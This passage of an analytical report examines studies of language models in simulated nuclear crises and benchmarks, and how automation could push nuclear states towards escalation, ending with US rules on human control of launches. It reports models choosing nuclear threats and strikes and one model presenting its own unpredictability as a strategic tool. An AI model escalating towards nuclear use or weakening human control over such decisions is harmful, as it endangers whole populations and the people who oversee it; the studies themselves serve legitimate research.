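Some of the remaining strikes may have been accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three levels, to imitate miscommunication or technical failure. A threat at 350 could therefore become a strike the model had not chosen. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

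Such accidents occurred in 86% of games, which is about what the rules would produce. If each action has a 10% chance of an accident and both sides spend ten turns at nuclear levels, at least one accident will occur 88% of the time. TechSpot wrongly took the 86% to mean that models had chosen more extreme actions than their reasoning supported.

Other summaries describe the 95% figure in different ways. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signals and threatened strikes. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), says the models "chose to deploy nuclear weapons" in 95% of scenarios. It is safest to say that at least one side reached level 450 or higher in 20 of 21 games, by choice or by accident. Most of those games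 probably included a simulated nuclear strike, but the paper's totals do not separate deliberate strikes from threats and accidents.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, which two specialists in international relations wrote from academic studies of past crises. Escalation is the subject of 76 scenarios, and there are 25 each on arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

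The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The program shuffles the order of the options each time.

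The main score is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that choose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers calculated it within each scenario first and then averaged across scenarios, so that scenarios with many versions would not carry extra weight. A model choosing at random would score 40%. The models' rates ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7.

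Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. However, the answers were often unstable.

| Model | All five runs gave the same answer | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
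| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

On average, all five runs agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. If asked the same question five times, DeepSeek would give a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear advice for about two prompts in five. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose "no escalation" most often, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%.

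The models' behaviour in a crisis did not predict their other advice. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, yet it declined arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Every model opposed building new nuclear weapons in almost all of its answers.

### Sensitivity to country and wording

Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. Averaged across the models, the nuclear-option rate was 31% when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. Some of this variation may be sensible, since Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Models also sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark cannot separate knowledge of a country's doctrine from prejudice about the country.

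To test the effect of wording, the researchers added one sentence describing a threat to the country's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, the sentences raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points. The researchers did not test the survival sentence alone, so they could not tell which sentence caused the increases.

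According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. All the benchmark's own prompts are in English.

The rate of nuclear use is lower in the benchmark than in the King's games partly because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each chose nuclear use in 2% of their turns, independently, at least one of them would use nuclear weapons in 48% of 16-turn games. That is still well below Payne's figure, even after the correction to 81%. The rest of the difference may come from an opponent that keeps escalating, rules that reward force, accidents, or the different models in the two studies.

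### An attempt to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They ran a version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and adding fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800 words.

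| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | Not stated exactly | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the models to de-escalate worked far better than giving them information about escalation. It also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in total across the ten unchanged simulations. This is good evidence that some of the aggression in earlier games came from careless set-up rather than a fixed property of the models.

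None of the ten simulations included a nuclear action, but the true rate could still be about one in four, and the countries continued to escalate over the 14 days. The study covers one small model, Mistral-7B, and one peaceful starting scenario. Elbaum and Panter consider the model a hard test because it lacks safety training, but a large model might respond differently to the same words. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

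If 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, other wording might increase it, as the benchmark's survival and strike sentences did for three models. A hurried officer describing a real crisis would probably use words like "existential threat" without intending to change the model's advice.

Lowering a model's temperature makes it give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is good. Jensen and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 1. A lower setting might improve their instability figures, but the team did not test this.

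### From a game to a command post

These simulations would be weak evidence about a human leader, who knows that nobody will die in a game. A language model, however, receives only text in both a game and a real crisis. It might treat the two much alike, or it might recognise the conventions of a game and play to win. Neither the King's games nor the benchmark can show which it would do.

Forcing models to choose from a list is a clearer weakness, because a human adviser can ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. In arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed cooperation with conditions. The forced choice probably had a modest effect on the escalation results, since specialists could match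 most of the models' alternatives to one of the original options. Only one alternative included a nuclear element.

The role descriptions may also have affected the models' behaviour. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders in his simulation was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini then described its own unpredictability as a strategic tool. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical descriptions, so the descriptions did not determine everything. They could still have made all three models more aggressive than neutral descriptions would have.

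Training texts are another possible cause. Payne suggests that models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Fiction could have a similar effect, because escalation makes a story about a crisis more exciting. Developers do not disclose their training data in enough detail for outsiders to check either explanation.

Agreement between models and experts is also weaker evidence if the models learned from the same strategic literature as the experts, because the two are then not independent. For example, in the simulations in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, countries tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war, and the strikes usually stayed limited. The article's author had reached similar conclusions through exercises and political analysis.

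No public evidence shows that any state has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions. They are much more likely to be used for staff work. Elbaum and Panter report that developers are building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and draft courses of action. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), xAI has agreed to let the US military use its Grok model in classified systems.

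The simulations measure which actions a model chooses, not how well it summarises intelligence. A model that plays an aggressive leader might still write accurate summaries. A summary can mislead through what it omits or how confident it sounds, and even a model that never recommends a nuclear strike could leave out the one report that contradicts a warning of attack.

Forecasting the opponent's moves is the part of Payne's games that most resembles staff work. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move on the escalation ladder 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. Depending on the model, 6% to 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low, which could mean expecting conventional war and facing a nuclear strike. Gemini twice predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 just before GPT-5.2 made its most extreme moves. All the opponents were language models,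 so these figures do not measure how well a model would predict a human leader's moves.

A more relevant experiment would give experienced officers the same set of reports, some with a model's summary and some without. The reports would include false alarms and gaps in the radar data, and the researchers would know which warnings were real. They could measure how often the summary left out an important fact and whether it improved the officers' judgement. Jensen and colleagues also call for studies of people and models working together, and for tests of complete systems with their own instructions, documents and tools.

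## How automation could lead nuclear states to escalate

AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if no language model recommended one, because automation can change how much time leaders think they have and how safe they believe their own weapons are. Much depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A country that trusts this ability can wait in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes strategic stability as neither side feeling pressure to strike first. He adds that militaries have barely begun to put newer AI into nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure its effect on stability.

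| Path to escalation | Main assumption | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | Leaders expect to lose weapons if they wait | Theory, with some observed Russian choices |
| Automated systems reacting to each other | Neither side pauses for human approval | Theory, simulations and a civilian accident |
| Attacks on satellites with two roles | The victim takes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one | Theory |
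| Search for hidden weapons | A rival believes the search could succeed | Theory, a targeting model and observed research |
| Missile defence combined with a first strike | Few of the rival's weapons survive | Calculation and observed objections |
| Action before launch | A rival discovers or suspects it | Theory and one observed war scare |
| Automated nuclear threats | The target believes nobody will stop the launch | Survey experiments |

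### Less time to decide

If software lets one side find and hit targets within minutes, the other side's leaders may feel they have to decide just as fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition over AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that some states might then let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They think this would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

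The argument assumes that waiting is costly, which is mainly a problem for missiles in silos.

Russia offers some evidence that fear of losing its weapons can push a country towards faster decisions. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how Russia once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. It later reinvested in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because it feared that the United States would learn to find the mobile missiles. A Sarmat silo would probably not survive an attack without a special close-in defence, so Russia might have to launch while the attack was under way. Russia's purchase of the Sarmat has been observed, but the motive is Geist and Lohn's interpretation.

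AI can also save time, for example by ruling out a false alarm sooner, but a president has more time to decide only if the time saved exceeds the time lost elsewhere. If software saves warning officers three minutes but a rival's new missile arrives five minutes sooner, the president has two minutes less.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Two automated systems can escalate together even if each seems moderate by itself. Suppose country A's software raises its alert level by 0.8 units for every unit country B adds, and B's software raises its own by 1.5 units for every unit A adds. Each full exchange multiplies the size of the original move by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so the moves double in size about every four exchanges. A's engineers would think their software was restrained, because it always responds with a smaller increase than B's. They could not find the problem by testing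 their software alone, because the escalation also depends on settings that B keeps secret.

Officials have four days to notice the doubling if they take a day over each exchange, but four minutes if software handles each one in a minute.

No public record shows two automated military systems escalating against each other. Language models did so in the simulated crises described earlier, but the closest real example comes from finance. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

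Designers could build pauses into automated military systems. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped end the fall in prices. But no authority can impose a pause on two armies at once, as an exchange can on its traders, and a country that paused alone might fear that its opponent would use the time to attack. A stronger reason to doubt that automation alone would cause nuclear escalation is that people still decide on nuclear alerts, so runaway escalation would probably begin with conventional forces and reach nuclear ones only if leaders misread it.

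### Satellites with nuclear and conventional roles

Since the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites mostly carry conventional traffic, an opponent in a conventional war would have a good military reason to disable one without planning a nuclear attack. US officials would see that they had lost part of their nuclear communications and might fear an imminent nuclear strike. The Pentagon increased the risk of escalation in its 2018 nuclear review by stating that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, command systems or warning systems.

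AI could make such a misunderstanding more likely on either side. On the attacker's side, software that ranks targets by their value to enemy troops would put this satellite near the top of the list, unless someone had also entered its nuclear role. A classifier used by the satellite's owner might report a natural fault as an attack.

Using separate satellites for nuclear orders and for communication with conventional troops helps, but it makes the loss of a nuclear satellite more alarming. Suppose officials initially see a 1% chance that their opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack, and that such an opponent would disable the satellite carrying nuclear orders 90% of the time. An opponent fighting only a conventional war would disable it 30% of the time if it also served troops, but only 1% of the time if it carried nothing except nuclear orders. Losing the satellite should then raise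 the officials' estimate of a nuclear attack to about 3% if it was shared, and to about 48% if it was not.

| Satellite's role | Chance that the opponent attacks it | Chance of a coming nuclear attack, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional | 31% | 3% |
| Nuclear only | 2% | 48% |

Separating nuclear from conventional satellite communications makes attacks on the nuclear system much rarer, but far more alarming if they occur. It would also make mistaking a fault for an attack more dangerous, because officials could no longer explain the loss as part of the conventional war. The Space Force's plan to separate this traffic is still sensible if opponents know which satellites carry nuclear communications and US operators can reliably tell a fault from an attack.

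Armies attack satellite communications in conventional wars. In February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled thousands of Viasat terminals as the invasion of Ukraine began. That network had no nuclear role, so the case doesn't show how a nuclear state would react.

Another remedy is to use so many satellites that losing a few hardly matters. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could undermine this approach by damaging a large number of satellites at once. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among Russia's projects.

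### Searching for mobile missiles and submarines

Countries hide nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that some will survive any attack. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, partly because an attacker doesn't know where all these weapons are. It argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

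The attacker needs near-perfect results. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five will survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only 0.6%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each one.

A launcher that has been found can still move while the weapon is in flight. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, but only 28 square kilometres after three. In RAND's model, covering the area where one launcher could be would take three of the larger warheads on US Trident missiles, or five of the smaller ones, if the submarine were ten minutes' missile flight away. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough, and conventional weapons fired from very close might work.

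AI would therefore be most useful to an attacker that already had weapons near the defender's launchers. Such a deployment would be visible, and Geist and Lohn warn that the defender might conclude it had to fire its missiles or lose them.

Experts at RAND workshops in 2017 disagreed about whether AI could learn to track a rival's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on using AI to generate fakes, thought states would always be able to fool it. Policy specialists at a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications links instead of the AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon believes that countermeasures could defeat even an AI far more intelligent than people.

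Fearon's reply is probably right for the near future, since hiding is usually cheaper than searching. But a rival can fear a search even if it would not work. Geist and Lohn argue that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works. Such fears have some basis in past behaviour. In the late 1980s, a US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles.

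Planners must also think decades ahead. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first US Columbia-class submarine takes 11 years to build and that the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest warhead changes typically take ten years. If AI speeds up the search for submarines, a country might not be able to replace its own submarines in time.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that AI could not give any country total dominance while its rivals kept secure second-strike forces. But they thought it could lead to arms races and riskier nuclear postures.

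### Missile defence after a first strike

A missile defence that could not stop a rival's full attack might still stop most of the rival's retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. If the rival launches 300 warheads, the country can fire one interceptor at each of 100 warheads. On average, it destroys 80 and 220 get through.

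Now suppose the country attacks first and leaves its rival with 30 warheads. It can fire three interceptors at each one and keep ten in reserve. The chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.008, so on average 30 × 0.008, or 0.24, warheads get through. The defence therefore stops more than 99% of the retaliation, compared with 27% of the full attack.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that defences in general need only stop the missiles that survive an initial attack. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale adds that a defence lets an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

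The result depends heavily on favourable assumptions, as a few changes show.

| Situation after a first strike | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| 30 survive, three shots each | 0.24 |
| 60 survive | 5.6 |
| 30 survive, but each interceptor works 55% of the time | 2.7 |
| 30 survive, each with two convincing decoys | 6 |
| 30 survive, each with nine convincing decoys | 22 |
| 30 survive, with a 10% chance that a shared fault disables every interceptor | 3.2 |

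The 55% figure is the success rate of US homeland interceptors in tests. With nine decoys per warhead, the defence faces 300 objects and can fire at only a third of them, so it stops eight of the 30 warheads. Even in the best case, there is a 21% chance that at least one warhead gets through. A rational leader would not start a nuclear war in peacetime at these odds.

The rival's planners still have reason to worry, because they do not know how well the interceptors work or how many of their own weapons would survive. If they are too optimistic, they could lose their deterrent. They may also fear pressure short of war, since a country that seems able to disarm them could demand concessions in a crisis.

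A rival can respond to missile defence by building more warheads, adding decoys or delivering weapons by other means, such as torpedoes or stealth bombers. It can also plan to launch on warning, before an incoming strike destroys its missiles, so that the defence faces 300 warheads instead of 30. Planning to launch on warning costs little, but a false alarm could then start a war.

### Russian and Chinese reactions to Golden Dome

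Russia and China called the Golden Dome programme "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement on 8 May 2025, before President Trump had announced his plans for it in detail. According to Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, the two governments accused Washington of deliberately seeking a first-strike capability and said this created serious obstacles to nuclear arms control.

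Russia and China objected to the scope of Golden Dome. Their statement described it as an "unconstrained, global and multi-tier" defence against all missiles, including those of equally strong opponents, according to TASS's *Russia, China believe that Golden Dome program is destabilizing* (2025). Earlier US homeland defences were officially meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea. The two countries also complained that the plan could turn space into a "battlefield", as The Moscow Times' *Russia and China criticize Trump’s Iron Dome for America plan* (2025) reported.

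Russia and China repeated the criticism in May 2026, after Presidents Putin and Xi met in Beijing. Their statement called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to the South China Morning Post, days after Xi and Trump had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026) says they also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for a landmark nuclear treaty. Schwartz and Horowitz, by contrast, mostly blame Russia for the end of New START, which limited US and Russian strategic weapons.

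These statements are partly propaganda, and both governments would gain politically from blaming the United States for an arms race. But the first-strike calculation shows the fear is not absurd, although the Congressional Budget Office expects either country could overwhelm the defence with a full attack.

Russia is developing several weapons that could get past missile defences, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic glide vehicles. Schwartz and Horowitz report that China has about 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035. If a first strike destroyed 90% of 600 warheads, 60 would survive and 5.6 of those would get past the 100 interceptors in the example. If it destroyed 90% of 1,500, 150 would survive and 70 would get through, more than 12 times as many from an arsenal two and a half times as large.

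These programmes predate Golden Dome. Russian television revealed the nuclear underwater drone, then called Status-6, in 2015, and China's expansion was under way before Trump ordered Golden Dome. Geist and Lohn saw Status-6 as a response to earlier US missile defences and to US weapons that could threaten Russia's forces. Golden Dome gives both countries another reason to continue, but nobody outside their governments can say how many weapons they would have built without it.

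### The case for defending against limited attacks

Supporters of Golden Dome reply that a defence is most useful against small attacks. The 100 interceptors in the example would have a 96% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of five. The Atlantic Council article cites American officials who believed that Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent into ending a conventional war. A defence could make such a strike look pointless, because the attacker would probably achieve little and still face retaliation. The article also presents Golden Dome as protection for the US second-strike capability, which would reduce a rival's incentive to attack first.

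Missile defence could also give leaders time to check whether an attack is real. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 indicated five missiles. A president who expected to stop that many could wait to see whether they were real, instead of considering retaliation before they landed. This is a serious advantage, particularly against North Korea, and even an imperfect defence could provide it.

A defence that can stop a limited attack can also help stop a weakened retaliation. Interceptors work the same way against five warheads launched by a reckless attacker as against five that survived an American first strike. The United States can say it does not intend to attack first, but Russia and China plan against what its weapons could do. A defence might therefore give a US president more time in a crisis while making Russian and Chinese leaders feel they have less. Limiting the number of interceptors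 would ease this problem, but it would also limit protection against larger attacks.

### Action against missiles before launch

Trump's order for Golden Dome also calls for ways to stop an attack before the missiles take off ("left of launch"). According to the Atlantic Council, these include cyber and electronic warfare. Stopping a missile on the ground avoids the problems of decoys and short flight times. AI could help by finding weaknesses in enemy networks or predicting a launch.

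This path to escalation begins if the rival discovers the operation. A country that finds foreign software in its launch network cannot tell whether the intruder plans to use it only to stop an attack or as part of a surprise attack. It may also wonder what else it has missed. Its leaders might then disperse their missiles, give local commanders permission to fire, or launch early in a crisis. The United States could hardly reassure them by explaining the operation, because that would let them block it.

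Secrecy can also make a country overconfident. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

Prediction adds another risk, which has a historical parallel. In the early 1980s, the Soviet intelligence services ran a programme known as RYaN to find signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. It included a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war, and there is no good evidence that the computer model caused the alert.

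The case for acting before launch is strongest when a small nuclear state is clearly preparing to fire. Disabling one missile with a cyberattack would be far better than letting it fly. But a cyberattack against Russia or China would probably miss some of their missiles and convince their leaders that a larger attack had begun.

### Automating nuclear threats

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to make a threat more believable. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver knows the first can no longer swerve.

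Many nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out against another nuclear state would invite devastating retaliation. That prospect would not stop a computer from launching unless programmers had designed it to take retaliation into account. A leader could therefore make a threat more credible by switching on an automatic launch system. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use automation to support an invasion.

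Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people keep control of the nuclear weapons, while in the other, an AI system will launch them automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
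|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | Up 12 points | Up | None (about 39% in both versions) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the expected risk of an accident | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

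In both surveys, automation made the threat more believable to the public, but it clearly weakened their support for defying the threat only in the first survey. Among the members of Parliament, it weakened support for defiance without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two guesses, made after seeing the results. The politicians may have felt less certain about a threat from a machine, since nobody can bargain with it, and they may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they backed down.

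Each survey found that automated threats were more credible, made respondents more willing to back down, or both. Only the first found both effects, so Schwartz and Horowitz oversimplify in their August 2026 article when they attribute both to the experiments as a whole.

The researchers also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Even so, 42% to 47% of the public in the first survey supported defying the threat. In reality, other countries would have trouble confirming this, because a leader could claim to have automated the launch while secretly keeping a way to cancel it.

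An automatic system would also be extremely dangerous to the country that used it. If it relied on a single sensor that gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours, as in the earlier warning example, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch during a 30-day crisis would be about 7%. A leader could add more sensors or a human check, but either would make the threat less automatic.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that opponents could manipulate the data such a system receives. Leaders also tend to guard their personal control over nuclear weapons. These are strong reasons to expect few states to try such a system, but a leader who is losing a war might still accept a 7% risk.

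No state is known to have tried to win a crisis by making an automated nuclear threat. The experiments are evidence that British respondents might react to such a threat, but not that Russia or any other country plans to make one.

### RAND's 2018 analysis and later research

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops with a total of 50 places, plus the model of attacks on mobile launchers. The participants agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. Most later work is still theoretical, although it has usefully developed the theory.

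The clearest disagreement is about automated launch. Geist and Lohn wrote that automating retaliation was not a logical way to force concessions from an opponent or keep a crisis stable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it might help force concessions. Their surveys, which are among the few experiments on any of these paths to escalation, give the argument some support, but they measure opinions about an imaginary crisis.

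The two bodies of work largely agree on timing. Participants in the RAND workshops expected the greatest danger just after AI made something new possible, when people would know least about its faults. Horowitz likewise describes an early period in which people overestimate a technology, followed by one in which they may trust it too little. The danger may not fade, however, since people also check highly accurate machines less carefully.

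Newer studies also consider much more powerful AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if states expect AI to give one country decisive military superiority, its rivals will have an incentive to attack before that happens. The RAND researchers mostly set such AI aside. The incentive is plausible in theory, but leaders would have to believe both that superiority is close and that war could prevent it.

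Horowitz's main prediction is that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI. If he is right, a missile defence that reduces Russia's or China's confidence could make them more willing to automate. The Soviet Perimeter system fits this prediction only partly, since by most accounts Soviet leaders rejected the fully automatic version.

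## United States rules on human control

American officials have rejected automatic nuclear launch in at least five statements since 2022, but the statements cover different steps. Some keep people involved both in informing the president and in carrying out the president's order. Others cover only the decision or only the steps after it.

| Document | What people must remain involved in | Legal force |
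|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a president can change |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use | Federal law, but only a statement of policy |
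| US Strategic Command testimony, March 2025 | The same as the 2022 review | A commander's description of policy |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | "All decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" | An unnamed official's statement to a newspaper |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | A statement to other governments, with no treaty obligation |

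General Cotton repeated the 2022 wording in his 2025 testimony, after the administration that wrote it had left office. The status of the review as a whole is less certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon did not plan a new one. By August a separate Nuclear Strategy Review was shifting policy towards more limited nuclear options, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Staff would presumably have to draft more of these options during a crisis, a task Strategic Command wants to speed up with AI. The promise about "informing" the president may therefore matter more than it did in 2022.

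### The legal force of section 1638

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is the only one of the five that Congress enacted, but it imposes few duties. It begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. Congress welcomes AI that could protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, improve planning or model how stockpiled weapons behave. It also urges care so that AI does not make the country's most important strategic assets easier to compromise.

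The section then states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. "Should" is weaker than "shall", and the section bans no spending and requires no inspections or reports. It mainly gives members of Congress a standard to hold officials to. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, overstates its effect by claiming that it ensures human control over the final authorisation. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced in 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by banning federal spending on an autonomous nuclear launch without meaningful human control.

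The three areas in section 1638 all concern nuclear weapons and the orders that reach them. Suppose software concluded by itself that an attack was under way and drafted a single response, the president approved it, and missile crews authenticated the order and fired. People would have taken every action in execution, as section 1638 calls for. The launch would still break the 2022 policy, because no person took part in the assessment that informed the president.

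In February 2026, a senior defence official told the Washington Post that no policy under consideration would give AI the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves the same gap, because it does not mention AI informing or executing that decision. In the same story, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, asked how far AI would affect the human decision.

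The omission of "informing" was probably not a change of policy, since the word appears again in the report to the treaty conference. But the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes from that report leaves out "all actions critical to". Without those words, the promise could be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or narrower, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The association treats the passage as reaffirming existing policy, and someone may simply have shortened the sentence.

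### What is critical to informing the president

The 2022 review does not define "critical". A very broad definition would make the promise impossible to keep, because warning satellites already use software to discard weak readings and nobody could approve each deletion. If the definition were very narrow, the promise would cover only formal steps, such as the warning teams' confidence report and the briefing by the head of Strategic Command, and AI could prepare everything the teams and the commander read.

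A more useful definition would depend on whether anyone could catch a mistake. An action would be critical if an error in it could change what the president believes, and nobody later in the chain had independent information that would expose it. Some of the uses of AI described earlier would then fall on either side:

- Filtering satellite readings is critical if the software deletes what it rejects, but less so if officers can recover the data in time.
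- Merging satellite and radar data into one assessment is critical, because officers can no longer compare two independent sensors.
- Summarising intelligence is critical if officials have no time to read the original reports.
- Drafting strike options is critical, because a president cannot choose an option that the software left out.
- Predicting equipment repairs usually is not, because engineers can inspect the equipment.

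Under this definition, a person who only approves the software's output would not count as in the loop. They would also need enough time and separate information to check it properly.

Human control is easier to maintain if the United States does not have to launch quickly. The Department of Defense's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review states that the country can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so, and that its forces can withstand an initial strike. The department expects to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If that is right, officers could check much more of the information before it reached the president. The promise of human control would be hardest to keep in a sudden, massive attack, when relying on AI would also be most tempting.

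### Nuclear surety and the two-person rule

Older safety rules probably restrict software near the weapons more than any of these statements do. Hays describes "nuclear surety" as the government's comprehensive approach to keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The Pentagon last reissued its main instruction on the subject in December 2024. Its long-standing standards require measures to prevent four things:

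- a nuclear explosion caused by an accident;
- deliberate arming or launch without proper authority;
- inadvertent arming or launch;
- a failure to keep the weapons secure.

The two-person rule helps prevent both deliberate unauthorised launches and inadvertent ones, because each person performing a critical task must know enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. Software that could complete such a task alone would defeat the rule. Designers therefore have to keep some steps that only people can take and that software cannot imitate.

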